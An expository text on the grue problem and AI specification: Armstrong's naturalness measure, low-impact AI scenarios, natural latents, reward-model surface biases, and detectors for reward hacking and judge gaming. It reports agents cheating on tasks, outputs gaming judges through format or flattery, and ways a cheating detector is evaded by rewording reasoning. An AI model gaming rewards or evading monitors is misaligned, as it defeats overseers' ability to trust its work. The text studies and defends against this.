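Goodman's predicate *grue* applies to green things examined before some future time $t$ and to blue things not examined before $t$. Suppose a gem expert has examined hundreds of emeralds before $t$, and all of them were green, and so also grue. She predicts that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green. If she generalised from "grue" instead, she would predict that it will be grue, and therefore blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the same observations support both predictions equally, and that anyone can construct infinitely many predicates like this.

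Neither grammar nor meaning shows which predicates are safe to generalise from, because the definitions of green and grue are symmetrical. In English, grue seems artificial because it is an either-or predicate that mentions a time, whereas green is simple. Langton and Lewis excluded either-or properties on similar grounds when they defined "intrinsic". But people whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that somebody examines before $t$ and that is grue, or that nobody examines before $t$ and that is bleen. In their language, green is the either-or predicate that mentions a time.

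Likewise, a robot whose basic concept was "fruit the noon rule accepts" could define edible fruit as fruit that the rule accepts before noon and rejects afterwards. So even if the noon rule is clumsy to state in English, the robot's representation of it may be simple.

A concept whose definition mentions a time can still be used in good hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives an example from cosmology, the concept of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang.

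Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, he chose the one with the better-established predicate, which here is "green" because people have made many more predictions with it than with "grue". This describes what people do, and it gives a designer some reason to write specifications in familiar words. It is less useful for a concept that a robot has formed in training, because people have no history of using that concept.

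### Telling the colour without a clock

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed a different answer. We can usually see that a thing is green without knowing the time, but we can hardly ever see that it is grue that way. Armstrong's version of grue depends on the current time, as the noon rule does, so a thing that stays green stops being grue at the set time. We can learn a stone's colour in a windowless room, and we can learn the time from a clock, but only very contrived evidence could convince us that the stone is currently grue without revealing either its colour or the time.

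Richard Swinburne pointed out the same asymmetry in 1968. The essay *The New Riddle of Induction* illustrates it with a princess from the Kingdom of Grue. A turtle gives her a sleeping pill, tosses a coin to decide whether to wake her before or after $t$, and then, in a room with no clock, asks her the colour of an emerald. To answer correctly in her own language, she would need colour vision that depended on the time even when she did not know what time it was.

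The essay calls the argument persuasive but incomplete, since a speaker of Grue could tell the same story about a princess from the Kingdom of Green. It adds that evolution gave our ancestors a reason to recognise poisonous green berries on any date, but none to build in a switch at $t$. A reader objects that this is circular, because people learned about evolution by generalising from past observations. The objection matters little to a designer, who is trying to build a robot, not refute a sceptic. But the evolutionary argument concerns human eyes. If a robot is trained only in the morning, success in training favours learning "edible" no more than learning the noon rule.

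In Armstrong's answer, whether a category is natural depends on the world and on the evidence available in it. He imagines a planet where several green suns are always visible and a blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green when the blue sun is down and blue when it is up, so the inhabitants have an everyday word for things that are grue. They can recognise a diamond by its hardness, without knowing the time or seeing its colour. They have discovered the property we call being white, or reflecting both green and blue light.

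Energy is one of the most useful quantities in physics. It is a sum of terms for an object's height, speed, temperature and composition, and if a philosopher had proposed adding these up, the total would have seemed as arbitrary as grue.

### Deriving the measure

To turn this idea into a formula, let $X$ be a circumstance, such as its being after $t$, and let $Z$ be a category that a thing may belong to. There are four combinations. Some evidence concerns only $X$, as a clock does, and some concerns only $Z$, as a look at the stone does if $Z$ is "green". By Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the probability of each combination by how strongly that combination predicts the evidence, after which we rescale the four numbers so that they add up to 1. If a piece of evidence bears on $X$ and $Z$ separately, the multipliers have this form:

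| | $Z$ | not $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | $f\,g$ | $f\,g'$ |
| not $X$ | $f'\,g$ | $f'\,g'$ |

Here $f$ and $f'$ measure how well the evidence fits $X$ and not-$X$, while $g$ and $g'$ do the same for $Z$ and not-$Z$. Multiply the two entries on one diagonal and divide by the product of the other two:

$$\frac{f g\cdot f' g'}{f g'\cdot f' g}=1$$

Everything cancels, including the rescaling, so evidence of this kind can change all four probabilities without changing the ratio formed from them. Evidence for "$X$ or $Z$ but not both" does change the ratio, because it raises the probabilities on one diagonal and lowers those on the other.

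Counting the possible changes shows that one condition is enough. Four probabilities that add up to 1 can vary in three independent ways. A shift towards $X$ is one and a shift towards $Z$ is another, and keeping the ratio constant rules out the third. Armstrong's measure is the variance of the logarithm of this ratio over the evidence $E$ that the agent expects to encounter:

$$\mathrm{Var}_E\left[\log\frac{P(X\wedge Z\mid E)\;P(\neg X\wedge\neg Z\mid E)}{P(X\wedge\neg Z\mid E)\;P(\neg X\wedge Z\mid E)}\right]$$

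The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". If the variance is zero, $Z$ is natural given $X$, and any two states of belief that the evidence could produce differ only by shifts towards or away from $X$ and $Z$. Exchanging $X$ and not-$X$ inverts the ratio, which changes the sign of the logarithm but not the variance.

Under this measure, $X$ and $Z$ can be dependent, as long as the evidence doesn't change how they are related. Suppose $X$ is that the cold store broke down overnight and $Z$ is that an apple is rotten. The probability is 0.4 that both are true, 0.4 that neither is, and 0.1 for each of the other two combinations, so the ratio is (0.4 × 0.4)/(0.1 × 0.1) = 16. The seller then smells the apple, and the smell is three times as likely from a rotten apple as from a sound one, whether or not the cold store broke down. The probabilities become 0.60 for both, 0.20 for neither,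 0.05 for a breakdown with a sound apple, and 0.15 for a rotten apple without a breakdown. The seller is now more confident that the store broke down (0.65 instead of 0.5), but the ratio is still 16.

### Green and grue compared

Let $X$ be the proposition that it is after time $t$, which has probability 0.5, and let $C$ be the proposition that a certain stone is green. All stones are green or blue, and the colour is independent of the time. The agent will look at the stone in poor light. This will move its probability for $C$ to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, and give it no information about the time.

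If the category is $C$ itself and the look suggests green, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05 on one diagonal and 0.05 and 0.45 on the other, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The same is true if the look suggests blue.

A stone is currently grue if it is green before $t$ or blue after $t$, so exactly one of $X$ and $C$ is true of it ($X$ XOR $C$). When a stone looks green, the probability that it is after $t$ and the stone is grue is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability that it is before $t$ and the stone is not grue is also 0.05. The other two combinations have probability 0.45 each. The product of the first two probabilities divided by the product of the other two is 1/81, and its natural logarithm is −4.39.

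| The look moves $P(C)$ to | Log ratio for "green" | Log ratio for "currently grue" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −4.39 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +4.39 |
| Variance | 0 | 19.3 |

With "edible" in place of "green" and noon in place of $t$, the same figures show that the noon rule is unnatural.

Calling grue a basic word does not change the score of 19.3, because the calculation uses probabilities rather than definitions, but different evidence can change it. If the agent had a detector for currently grue stones that revealed neither the colour nor the time, and that moved the probability of "grue" to 0.9 or 0.1, grue would score 0 and green 19.3. Armstrong warns that a demented human or a powerful AI could cause this by hiding things in boxes, smashing the clocks and installing detectors for the strange category everywhere. A category that is natural when the designers check it may therefore become unnatural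 later.

### Presidents and nuclear war

Armstrong wanted the measure for a problem he describes in *The president didn't die*. In it, an AI behaves well if the US president dies on a certain 1 April, but nobody can define that good behaviour. The designers want the AI to behave well if the president lives, too. The problem is an early form of what researchers now call concept extrapolation.

Good behaviour in one circumstance does not guarantee good behaviour in another. Suppose the vice president would start a nuclear war on taking office. An AI with the rule "launch a coup if the vice president becomes president" is safe whether the president lives or dies. But if the president dies on 2 April, an AI with the rule "launch a coup on 2 April" would behave the same way, even though its rule would have been disastrous if the president had lived.

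Several remedies fail. If the designers stop the AI from using the president's death in its decisions, it can use news reports of the death instead. If they make it believe the president is dead whatever it sees, it has to explain signs of a living president by an ever larger conspiracy, and eventually by rejecting the laws of physics. Another design would let the AI learn normally but set this one fact to "dead" before each prediction. If the death makes nuclear war certain, the AI would act as if the war had happened, for example by digging under imaginary rubble in an intact Paris.

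A more promising idea is to define the AI's values in terms of other events, such as whether there is a nuclear war, without mentioning the president. But this requirement still allows an event like "nuclear war if the president dies and peace if the president lives". An AI that valued this event's absence would be safe if the president died and dangerous otherwise. The event's definition has the same form as grue's, and the measure is supposed to exclude it.

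### Two robots and an asteroid

The most ambitious use of the measure builds on *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, in which Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition of "low impact" that would keep a powerful AI from changing the world extensively even if its goal were dangerous. But people may want such an AI to do something important. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* describes a scenario in which an asteroid is on course for the Earth and a laser might deflect it. One AI supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and another supplies the vertical one.

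Now let $X$ be the statement that the other AI is switched on. The designers require each AI to have a low impact if $X$ is false. If the other AI is off, the laser will miss no matter which coordinate this AI gives, so giving the right one counts as low impact and the AI has no reason to withhold it. Both AIs are almost certain to be on, and together they hit the asteroid.

In the harder version, each AI designs a robot that moves around for a while before it aims the laser. The robot will probably meet the other robot, conclude that $X$ is true and realise that a correct aim would have an enormous impact. To keep it from changing its mind, each AI must write the robot's goal in terms of events $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ that are natural given $X$. These events must also keep within a bound on how much their probability swings:

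$$\frac{1}{100}\;\le\;\frac{P(Z_1=a_1, Z_2=a_2,\ldots\mid X)}{P(Z_1=a_1, Z_2=a_2,\ldots\mid\neg X)}\;\le\;100$$

for every combination of values $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ that the events can take.

The bound is there because nobody can check an AI's behaviour in every possible case. Suppose the AI misbehaves only in a combination of events with a probability of one in a million when the other AI is off. The bound limits that probability to at most one in ten thousand when the other AI is on.

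"There is another robot here" breaks the bound because it is almost certain in one case and almost impossible in the other, so the robot's goal cannot refer to it. "The asteroid hits the Earth" can stay within the bound if the laser cuts the chance of impact by a factor of ten. For example, if the chance of impact falls from 90% to 9%, the chance of a miss rises from 10% to 91%, a factor of about 9. But if the asteroid were 99.95% certain to hit, the same laser would raise the chance of a miss from 0.05% to about 90%, a factor of 1,800, and the construction would exclude the event the designers care about.

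The proposal also requires that no event split into natural parts that swing more than the whole. Otherwise a designer or an AI could hide the swing of an event that depends heavily on $X$ by bundling it with others that do not.

If the AI cannot build a robot under these restrictions, it does nothing, and if it finds a way round the attempt to raise its impact, it does very little. Both failures are tolerable. But if the conditions against hidden parts are faulty, nothing guarantees that the AI will behave safely.

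Commenters found problems with the construction. One asked whether the robot's goal could be to create a further AI with fixed source code that would take drastic steps to get the right coordinate only if $X$ is true. Whether somebody creates this program does not depend on $X$, so the event seems to qualify. The reply was that such an event splits into parts. If the program were an AI that would start a nuclear war only if $X$ is true, a later nuclear war would be evidence that the program had existed if $X$ was true but not otherwise. The commenter then noted that the same reasoning excludes "the vertical coordinate was correct", because the laser's destruction of the asteroid is evidence for that only if the other AI was on. This led to the suggestion that the goal refer instead to the asteroid hitting the Earth.

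The size of the bound is a more serious difficulty, because a factor of 100 would allow the probability of nuclear war to rise from 0.1% to 10%. The discussion produced a stricter bound of 2 with an exception for deflecting the asteroid, but to write that exception the designers have to specify in advance which large effect they want. The proposal is marked as unclear and in need of redoing, and it ends in doubt about whether the idea is sound. It is best read as a sketch of what a solution would need.

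### What the score can miss

A designer has to choose $X$ before calculating the measure, so the measure can only check for a dependence that someone already suspects. A designer who suspects that the time of day matters can test for it and catch the noon rule. The same test would miss a rule that switched with the phase of the moon.

The choice of $E$ matters just as much. If the only evidence were a clock, green and grue would both score 0, because a clock never changes the ratio. $E$ must therefore include evidence that bears on the supposed target. The asteroid proposal fixes $E$ in advance as a random sample of places in space at the moment when both AIs start, a theoretical quantity that no AI can physically alter. A robot could still smash clocks, but doing so would not improve a category's score. The formula also fails if evidence makes one of the four combinations certain or impossible,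 and Armstrong sets such cases aside.

Real evidence seldom gives a score of exactly 0. For example, anyone who believes a note saying that a stone is either green by day or blue by night has received evidence about the combination that the measure forbids. A designer therefore has to accept low scores above 0, but a bad category can also have a low score. Suppose a rule accepts edible fruit every morning and nearly every afternoon, but accepts inedible fruit instead on one afternoon in a hundred, chosen unpredictably. With the same evidence as before, its variance is about 0.007, compared with 19.3 for the noon rule, even though it will deliver bad fruit on three or four afternoons a year.

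Armstrong proposes fixing this by comparing categories with one another. A category fails if another category agrees with it in one of the four combinations and has a lower score. "Edible" agrees with this mixed rule every morning and scores 0, so the mixed rule fails. Armstrong is unsure whether this definition captures what he intends.

For reward specifications, the measure's most important limit is that it does not detect ordinary proxies. Let $X$ be that there is paint in the shed and $Z$ that an item is red. The definition of "red" does not refer to paint, and a camera that detects redness equally well whether or not there is paint in the shed supplies evidence about $Z$ alone. The score is therefore 0, even though paint is what breaks the link between redness and edibility. "Marked by the inspector" also scores 0 if $X$ is that the inspector is careless, as long as the robot can detect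 a mark equally well whoever made it. In both cases, $X$ affects whether the property is a good sign of the target, but the measure depends only on how evidence bears on the property itself.

The measure can also reject a legitimate target. Suppose a council wants a street lamp to be on at night and off by day. Measured with an electricity meter that shows whether the lamp is on but not the time, this target scores 19.3, the same as grue. The measure can only bring the circumstance to the designer's attention. As with the museum and its Picasso, she has to ask the principal whether it belongs in the target.

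### Natural latents

A later approach does not use a list of suspected circumstances. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept in one model of the world must have a counterpart in another. Their question comes from the pointers problem, because a designer cannot point an AI at a hidden variable in her own model unless the AI's model contains the same information.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables. Take two of these observations, $O_1$ and $O_2$. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions:

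- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, learning $O_1$ reveals nothing further about $O_2$.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$.

Temperature is an example. Any small region of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant region.

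The main theorem is that if a variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations, it determines any variable $\Lambda'$ that each observation determines. In the exact case, the two observations are independent once $\Lambda$ is fixed, but we can still calculate $\Lambda'$ from either of them and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

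If Alice's hidden variable is natural, anyone who knows Bob's can work out hers, provided that Bob's also mediates between the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no other kind of variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob can use either $O_1$ or $O_2$ as his hidden variable, because each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable determines the other's.

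The results also hold approximately. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. After seeing the second batch, she has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

This is a stronger kind of result than Armstrong's because it covers every model Bob might have, subject to the stated conditions. But Alice and Bob must make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see into two observations, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible, but the agents still have to find it.

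Natural latents do not settle Goodman's puzzle either. Suppose all the fruit in a crate comes from one batch, and a robot examines each half of the crate separately. Let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be what it learns from the two halves, each including a clock reading, with both readings on the same side of noon. The natural latent is then roughly a pair of facts: whether the batch is edible and whether it is after noon. Whether the noon rule accepts the batch and whether it is after noon together carry exactly the same information, and the two pairs are equivalent under the theorem. The theorem establishes what information the two agents share, but not which part of it should be the goal.

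Redness causes the same problem without involving time. Suppose every edible batch that Alice and Bob have modelled was red and every inedible one was green. Colour and edibility then determine each other, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too, and the theorem can't be used to distinguish them. Alice and Bob could translate each other's concepts perfectly for those batches and still disagree about how to classify the first crate of edible green pears.

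## Surface features in learned reward models

People's choices between texts can be ambiguous in the same way as batches of fruit in which redness and edibility always go together. Suppose the fruit seller uses a reward model to train a chatbot that answers customers' questions. The labellers who compared its replies may have preferred the correct ones, but those replies may also have been longer, used more bullet points or agreed with the customer more often. A writer can often change these *surface features* without changing the substance of the reply.

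### Fitting a reward model to choices

A labeller sees a prompt $x$ with two replies and chooses one. Call the chosen reply $y^w$ and the rejected one $y^l$. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, the *reward head*, which converts the language model's internal summary of the prompt and reply into a single score $r(x,y)$. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the standard loss that training tries to minimise:

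$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^w)-r(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function that turned score differences into probabilities in the orchard example, now applied to whole replies instead of clips. This ignores the possibility that labellers also judge a reply by what they expect it to lead to. If the model scores the chosen reply 2 points above the other, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen reply 2 points below, the loss is 2.13.

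With a linear reward head, the score is a weighted sum of internal features. Training reduces the loss in small steps, each of which shifts the weights towards the features of the chosen reply and away from those of the rejected one. The shift is larger when the prediction was worse. A feature that is more common in chosen replies therefore gains weight at first, regardless of why it is more common. Later steps remove this weight only if the data include enough pairs in which the feature does not coincide with the real reason for the choice.

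Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply is correct and has a bulleted list, while the other is wrong and has no list. The labellers choose the correct reply in 900 pairs. If the model adds one weight for correctness and another for a list, only the sum of the two weights affects the loss, which is lowest when the sum is log 9, or about 2.20.

| Weight for correctness | Weight for a list | Predicted choice of the correct reply in the training pairs | Predicted choice of a correct plain reply over a wrong one with a list |
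|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 10% |

All three models fit the data equally well. If both weights start at 0, every step changes them equally, and both end at 1.10. But if the network represents lists twice as strongly as correctness, a list ends up adding four times as much to the score as correctness does. The figure in the last column is then about 21%. This imbalance is plausible because a list is easier to detect than a mistake about storing pears.

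The seller could add 100 pairs in which a correct plain reply competes with a wrong one that has a list. If the labellers chose the correct reply 90 times, the best weight for a list would be 0. If they chose it only 60 times, the best weights would be about 1.30 for correctness and 0.90 for a list. The list would then earn reward because it had influenced the labellers, and more data from the same people would not change that. Agreement with the user can earn reward because it correlates with correctness, if most users in the data were right, or because labellers like it.

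If a reward model gives equal weight to lists and correctness, a chatbot trained on it gains as much by adding a list to a wrong reply as by correcting the reply. Adding a list is easier, so training can break the correlation between lists and correctness, as it can with other correlated proxies. Reliance on style seems to be common. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models perform close to chance on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

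### Counterfactual invariance

Yang and colleagues use a causal graph to describe the problem. A prompt and reply contain *causal factors*, which determine how good the reply really is, and *non-causal factors*, such as length and style. In a standard reward model, both kinds of factor affect the score, but the designers want only the causal factors to affect it.

Without the other arrow, the score would stay the same if somebody changed only the incidental factors. This condition is *counterfactual invariance*. If $y(c,n)$ is the reply with wanted factors $c$ and incidental factors $n$, it requires

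$$r\big(x,\,y(c,n)\big)=r\big(x,\,y(c,n')\big)\quad\text{for all } c,\,n,\,n'$$

Yang and colleagues give a different formula, which requires the score to be statistically independent of the incidental factors. This would be too strict for the seller's 1,000 pairs. A reward model that scored only correctness would give higher scores to replies with lists, because those were the correct ones. It would fail the condition, even though adding a list to a reply would never change the reply's score.

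The designer can't tell from either condition which factors are incidental, and this can be hard to decide, as with length. A customer who asks how to keep apples through the winter needs several paragraphs, while one who asks if the shop opens on Sundays needs a line. Shortening the storage advice removes steps the customer wants, whereas padding it adds only repetition. Length is therefore partly a sign of content people want, and the right length depends on the prompt. A customer may also ask for exactly 200 words, which makes length part of the target.

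An invariance requirement should therefore specify which change should not affect the reward, such as expressing the same content in more words. In *One Bias After Another*, for example, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) aim to keep verbosity alone from making a reward model prefer an incorrect answer, not to make the model neutral about length in general. *SteerRM* also mentions a method by Bu and colleagues that changes the weight of length according to context.

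### Paired answers that differ in one feature

The most direct test for a surface feature is to change it in a reply and score both versions. Fein and colleagues did this with five reward models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be short or long.

For each problem, they had a language model produce a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect solution of similar length (184 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first using the concise correct version and then the wordy one. For an unbiased model, the two rates would be equal.

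All five models had a statistically significant gap, but not in the same direction. An older model built on DeBERTa was no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was wordy. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias.

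One study tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five reward models tested instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

The same pairs can be used for a repair. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal activity over the wordy answers, subtract the average over the concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents verbosity. They then remove the part of each activity vector $h$ that lies along it, before the reward head computes a score:

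$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

This significantly reduced the length and hedging biases without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. After the hedging correction, the models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they got wrong, as one would want. The method also reduced a preference based on the order of the answers. Biases toward agreeing with the user and toward the style of particular language models resisted it. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two biases depend on context and are entangled with signs of quality, so no single direction captures them.

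The test is less reliable when the rewriting changes more than the intended feature. A language model that makes a solution wordier may also make it clearer, or closer to the model's own style, and the gap would then include the effects of those changes. The blue dye for Fred's food had the same problem.

### Evaluator stress tests

Paired answers test a reward model before anybody uses it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply a similar idea to the outputs of a model in training. The evaluator in their main experiments is a *judge*, a language model that grades answers. The stress test takes an answer and makes five versions with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. It also makes five versions with different wording or only the key information, in the original format. Let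 $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ be the average drops in score for the two groups. The test computes

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. It flags the answer if $G$ is above a threshold, which was 0.6 in the experiments.

In one example from Akter and colleagues, a clear summary lost 0.08 when its format changed and 0.15 when its content changed, so $G$ is about 0.35 and the test does not flag it. A repetitive answer full of headers lost 0.31 when its format changed and gained 0.12 when its content changed. This makes $G$ about 1.6, although they state that it lies between 0 and 1. The test still correctly flags the repetitive answer, but $G$ is hard to interpret when a drop is negative.

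The content versions are also a problem because automatic checks reject any version, of either kind, whose meaning differs too much from the original. A judge that graded only meaning would therefore barely change its score for either group, and $G$ would be a ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

The full system combines the stress test with a detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human judgements, and another that looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. Akter and colleagues tested the system on 1,200 outputs that people had labelled. Of the outputs it flagged, 71.7% were gaming the judge, and it found 75.2% of all the gamed outputs. If 170 outputs in 1,000 were gamed, the system would flag about 180, about 50 of them wrongly, and miss about 40. Without the stress test, the two rates fell to 68.1% and 70.8%. The abstract gives higher figures for the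 full system, 74.2% and 78.6%, but these match the results for the best single combination of task and judge, which was summaries graded by GPT-4.

The system raised an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people noticed that quality was declining. While a model trained on summaries graded by GPT-4, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human judgements fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Akter and colleagues also adapted the test to simulated robots and games, where it changes details such as the physics settings to see if a high reward depends on a bug in the simulator. It detected 81.7% of the reward hacking there, and 78.4% of its alarms were correct.

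The stress test by itself caught 76.4% of the gaming that depended on format, but only 11.7% of the answers that won points by agreeing with the user, since an answer can flatter the user in any format. It also caught only 14.2% of confident fabrications and 18.3% of invented citations. The detector based on human judgements caught between 67% and 71% of each of the last three kinds.

### A detector that reads an agent's record

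Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, train a detector on labelled examples instead of altering outputs. Their examples come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents doing command-line tasks. Each record contains the task, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their results. It also has yes-or-no labels for whether the agent got the reward, whether it cheated, and whether somebody had told it to cheat.

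A network with about 14 million parameters converts each record into a point on a sphere. Training places the points so that the distance between two records reflects how many labels they differ on. A simple classifier then uses a point's position to estimate the probability that the agent cheated. The network trained on a laptop in 15 hours.

On 690 new records, the detector scored 0.947 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used above for measurement tampering. It caught 83% of the cheating at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest records. On a subset of 442 records, which leaves out agents that were told to cheat but did not, the small detector scored 0.965 and caught 91%, while GPT-5.4, a large language model, scored 0.951 and caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the detector costs about a ten-thousandth as much to run as GPT-5.4.

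Much of this success depends on what the agents write about their own actions. Without the reasoning text, the detector's score fell to 0.62 and it caught 9% of the cheating. A detector trained from the start on records without that text scored 0.76 and caught 23%. When a language model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected cases and left the commands unchanged, 7 were no longer detected. In a separate test on artificial sequences, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of cheating from 0.003 to 0.877.

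The detector therefore relies on a proxy of its own, suspicious wording, which can fail to indicate cheating when an agent writes differently. Training an agent against the detector might change the agent's wording without stopping the cheating. All the cheating in the data also came from agents instructed to cheat. Belenky and colleagues discarded a third of those records because the text still mentioned the instruction, but agents that discover a shortcut unprompted may behave and write differently.

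### Separating the factors inside the model

A different kind of repair builds the causal graph into the reward model. Yang and colleagues split the language model's internal summary into two parts, $z^c$ for causal factors and $z^{nc}$ for the rest. Training has four aims:

- The reward head, which receives only $z^c$, must predict the labellers' choices.
- A penalty limits how much information $z^c$ carries.
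- A decoder must be able to rebuild the original summary from both parts, so that what $z^c$ omits goes into $z^{nc}$.
- A second head tries to predict the choices from $z^{nc}$, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.

The table compares this method with a standard reward model. The first four rows give the percentage of pairs the reward model ranks correctly, and the last two give the percentage of mathematics problems solved by a language model trained with that reward model.

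| Test | Standard | Factored |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics pairs, same source as training | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Mathematics pairs, other sources | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue pairs, same source as training | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue pairs, other sources | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Problems solved, same source as training | 67.8 | 74.0 |
| Problems solved, other sources | 83.1 | 89.6 |

Designers who compare reward models by ranking accuracy alone could miss failures that appear when a language model is trained on the scores. Another method in the comparison, InfoRM, ranked 66.1% of the first group of pairs correctly, only 1.8 points below the standard model. But a language model trained on InfoRM's scores solved 48.0% of the problems in the fifth row, down from 66.9% before that training.

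Yang and colleagues also tested two surface features directly, length and a fixed opening phrase. They grouped preferred solutions by length and found that the factored model's average score hardly varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. However, they did not compare the same solution at different lengths. To test the opening phrase, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred replies and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on familiar kinds of dialogue fell by 11.4 points for the standard model and 1.7 points for the factored model.

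It is unclear why the method works as well as it does. The added phrase helps to predict the labels, so including it in $z^c$ serves the first aim and removing it from $z^{nc}$ serves the fourth. Nothing in the four aims identifies the phrase as incidental. In the seller's 1,000 pairs, a list and a correct answer predict the choices equally well, so these aims would not lead the network to keep one and discard the other. The limit on information may explain part of the result, but Yang and colleagues do not prove that $z^c$ will contain the factors people want.

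### A guarantee and its assumptions

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove results of this kind in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that hidden factors generate the text and ask when an algorithm can recover the wanted ones, meaning that it finds a representation containing all the information in those factors and nothing else.

Their first theorem applies when the designer can name an incidental feature $S$, such as length, and measure it in each text. It divides the hidden factors into those that depend statistically on $S$ and those that do not, and shows that the second group is recoverable. The theorem assumes that the text determines all the factors and that $S$ has a rich enough influence. The second assumption means that if an event involves the first group in any way that the second group alone cannot express, its probability must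 differ between at least two values of $S$, such as "short" and "long".

The theorem's guarantee covers only wanted factors that are independent of $S$. In the seller's data, correct replies had lists and wrong ones did not, so correctness depends statistically on lists. The division would put correctness in the same group as the lists, and a reward model trained on the other group would lose both. To use the guarantee, the seller would need data in which lists and correctness vary independently.

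The second theorem does not need anyone to name the incidental feature. It uses several labellers, each of whom judges by some of the factors. Suppose one labeller values correctness, clarity and lists, while another values correctness, clarity and length. The factors they share are correctness and clarity, and the theorem shows that an algorithm can recover the shared factors if certain conditions hold:

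- Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of factors plus independent noise.
- The distribution of rewards determines the underlying weighted sum.
- The factors vary enough across texts that none of them is a fixed combination of the others.
- The labellers' weights also vary enough, which takes at least as many independent sets of weights as there are factors.
- The weights do not happen to cancel out in some special combination.

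For the shared factors to be the wanted ones, every labeller must also care about every wanted factor, and no incidental factor may influence all the labellers. The second condition is a serious restriction, because if all the labellers like replies that agree with them, the method can't distinguish agreement from a wanted factor. The first can fail too. If only labellers with allergies care about nut warnings, the method will discard the warnings.

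The experiments test only the case where the feature is named. In one, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to training replies so that the phrase correlated with correct answers, then weakened the correlation in the test data. Another used shoe reviews in which positive training examples mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the test conditions. Guessing scores about 0.5.

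| Model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier method that penalises dependence on the feature | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The improvement is large, but 0.63 is not far above guessing, and the models were built from BERT and GPT-2, which are small and old. Separating the factors also explains less of the improvement than the table suggests. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model on *all* the recovered factors, including the incidental ones, its lowest accuracy on the shoe reviews was 0.55. Most of the rise from 0.31 to 0.60 therefore came from the new representation itself. Leaving out the incidental factors had a larger effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

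### Searching for features nobody suspected

Most of these methods start from a feature that somebody already suspects. A designer who has never thought about hedging will not write the hedged versions, and a stress test that changes only the format will miss flattery. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes the same criticism of methods that edit a trained reward model, because they apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance. Correcting a single bias may also shift optimisation to others, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues. A likely reason, given by Fein and colleagues, is that surface features correlate with each other as well as with quality.

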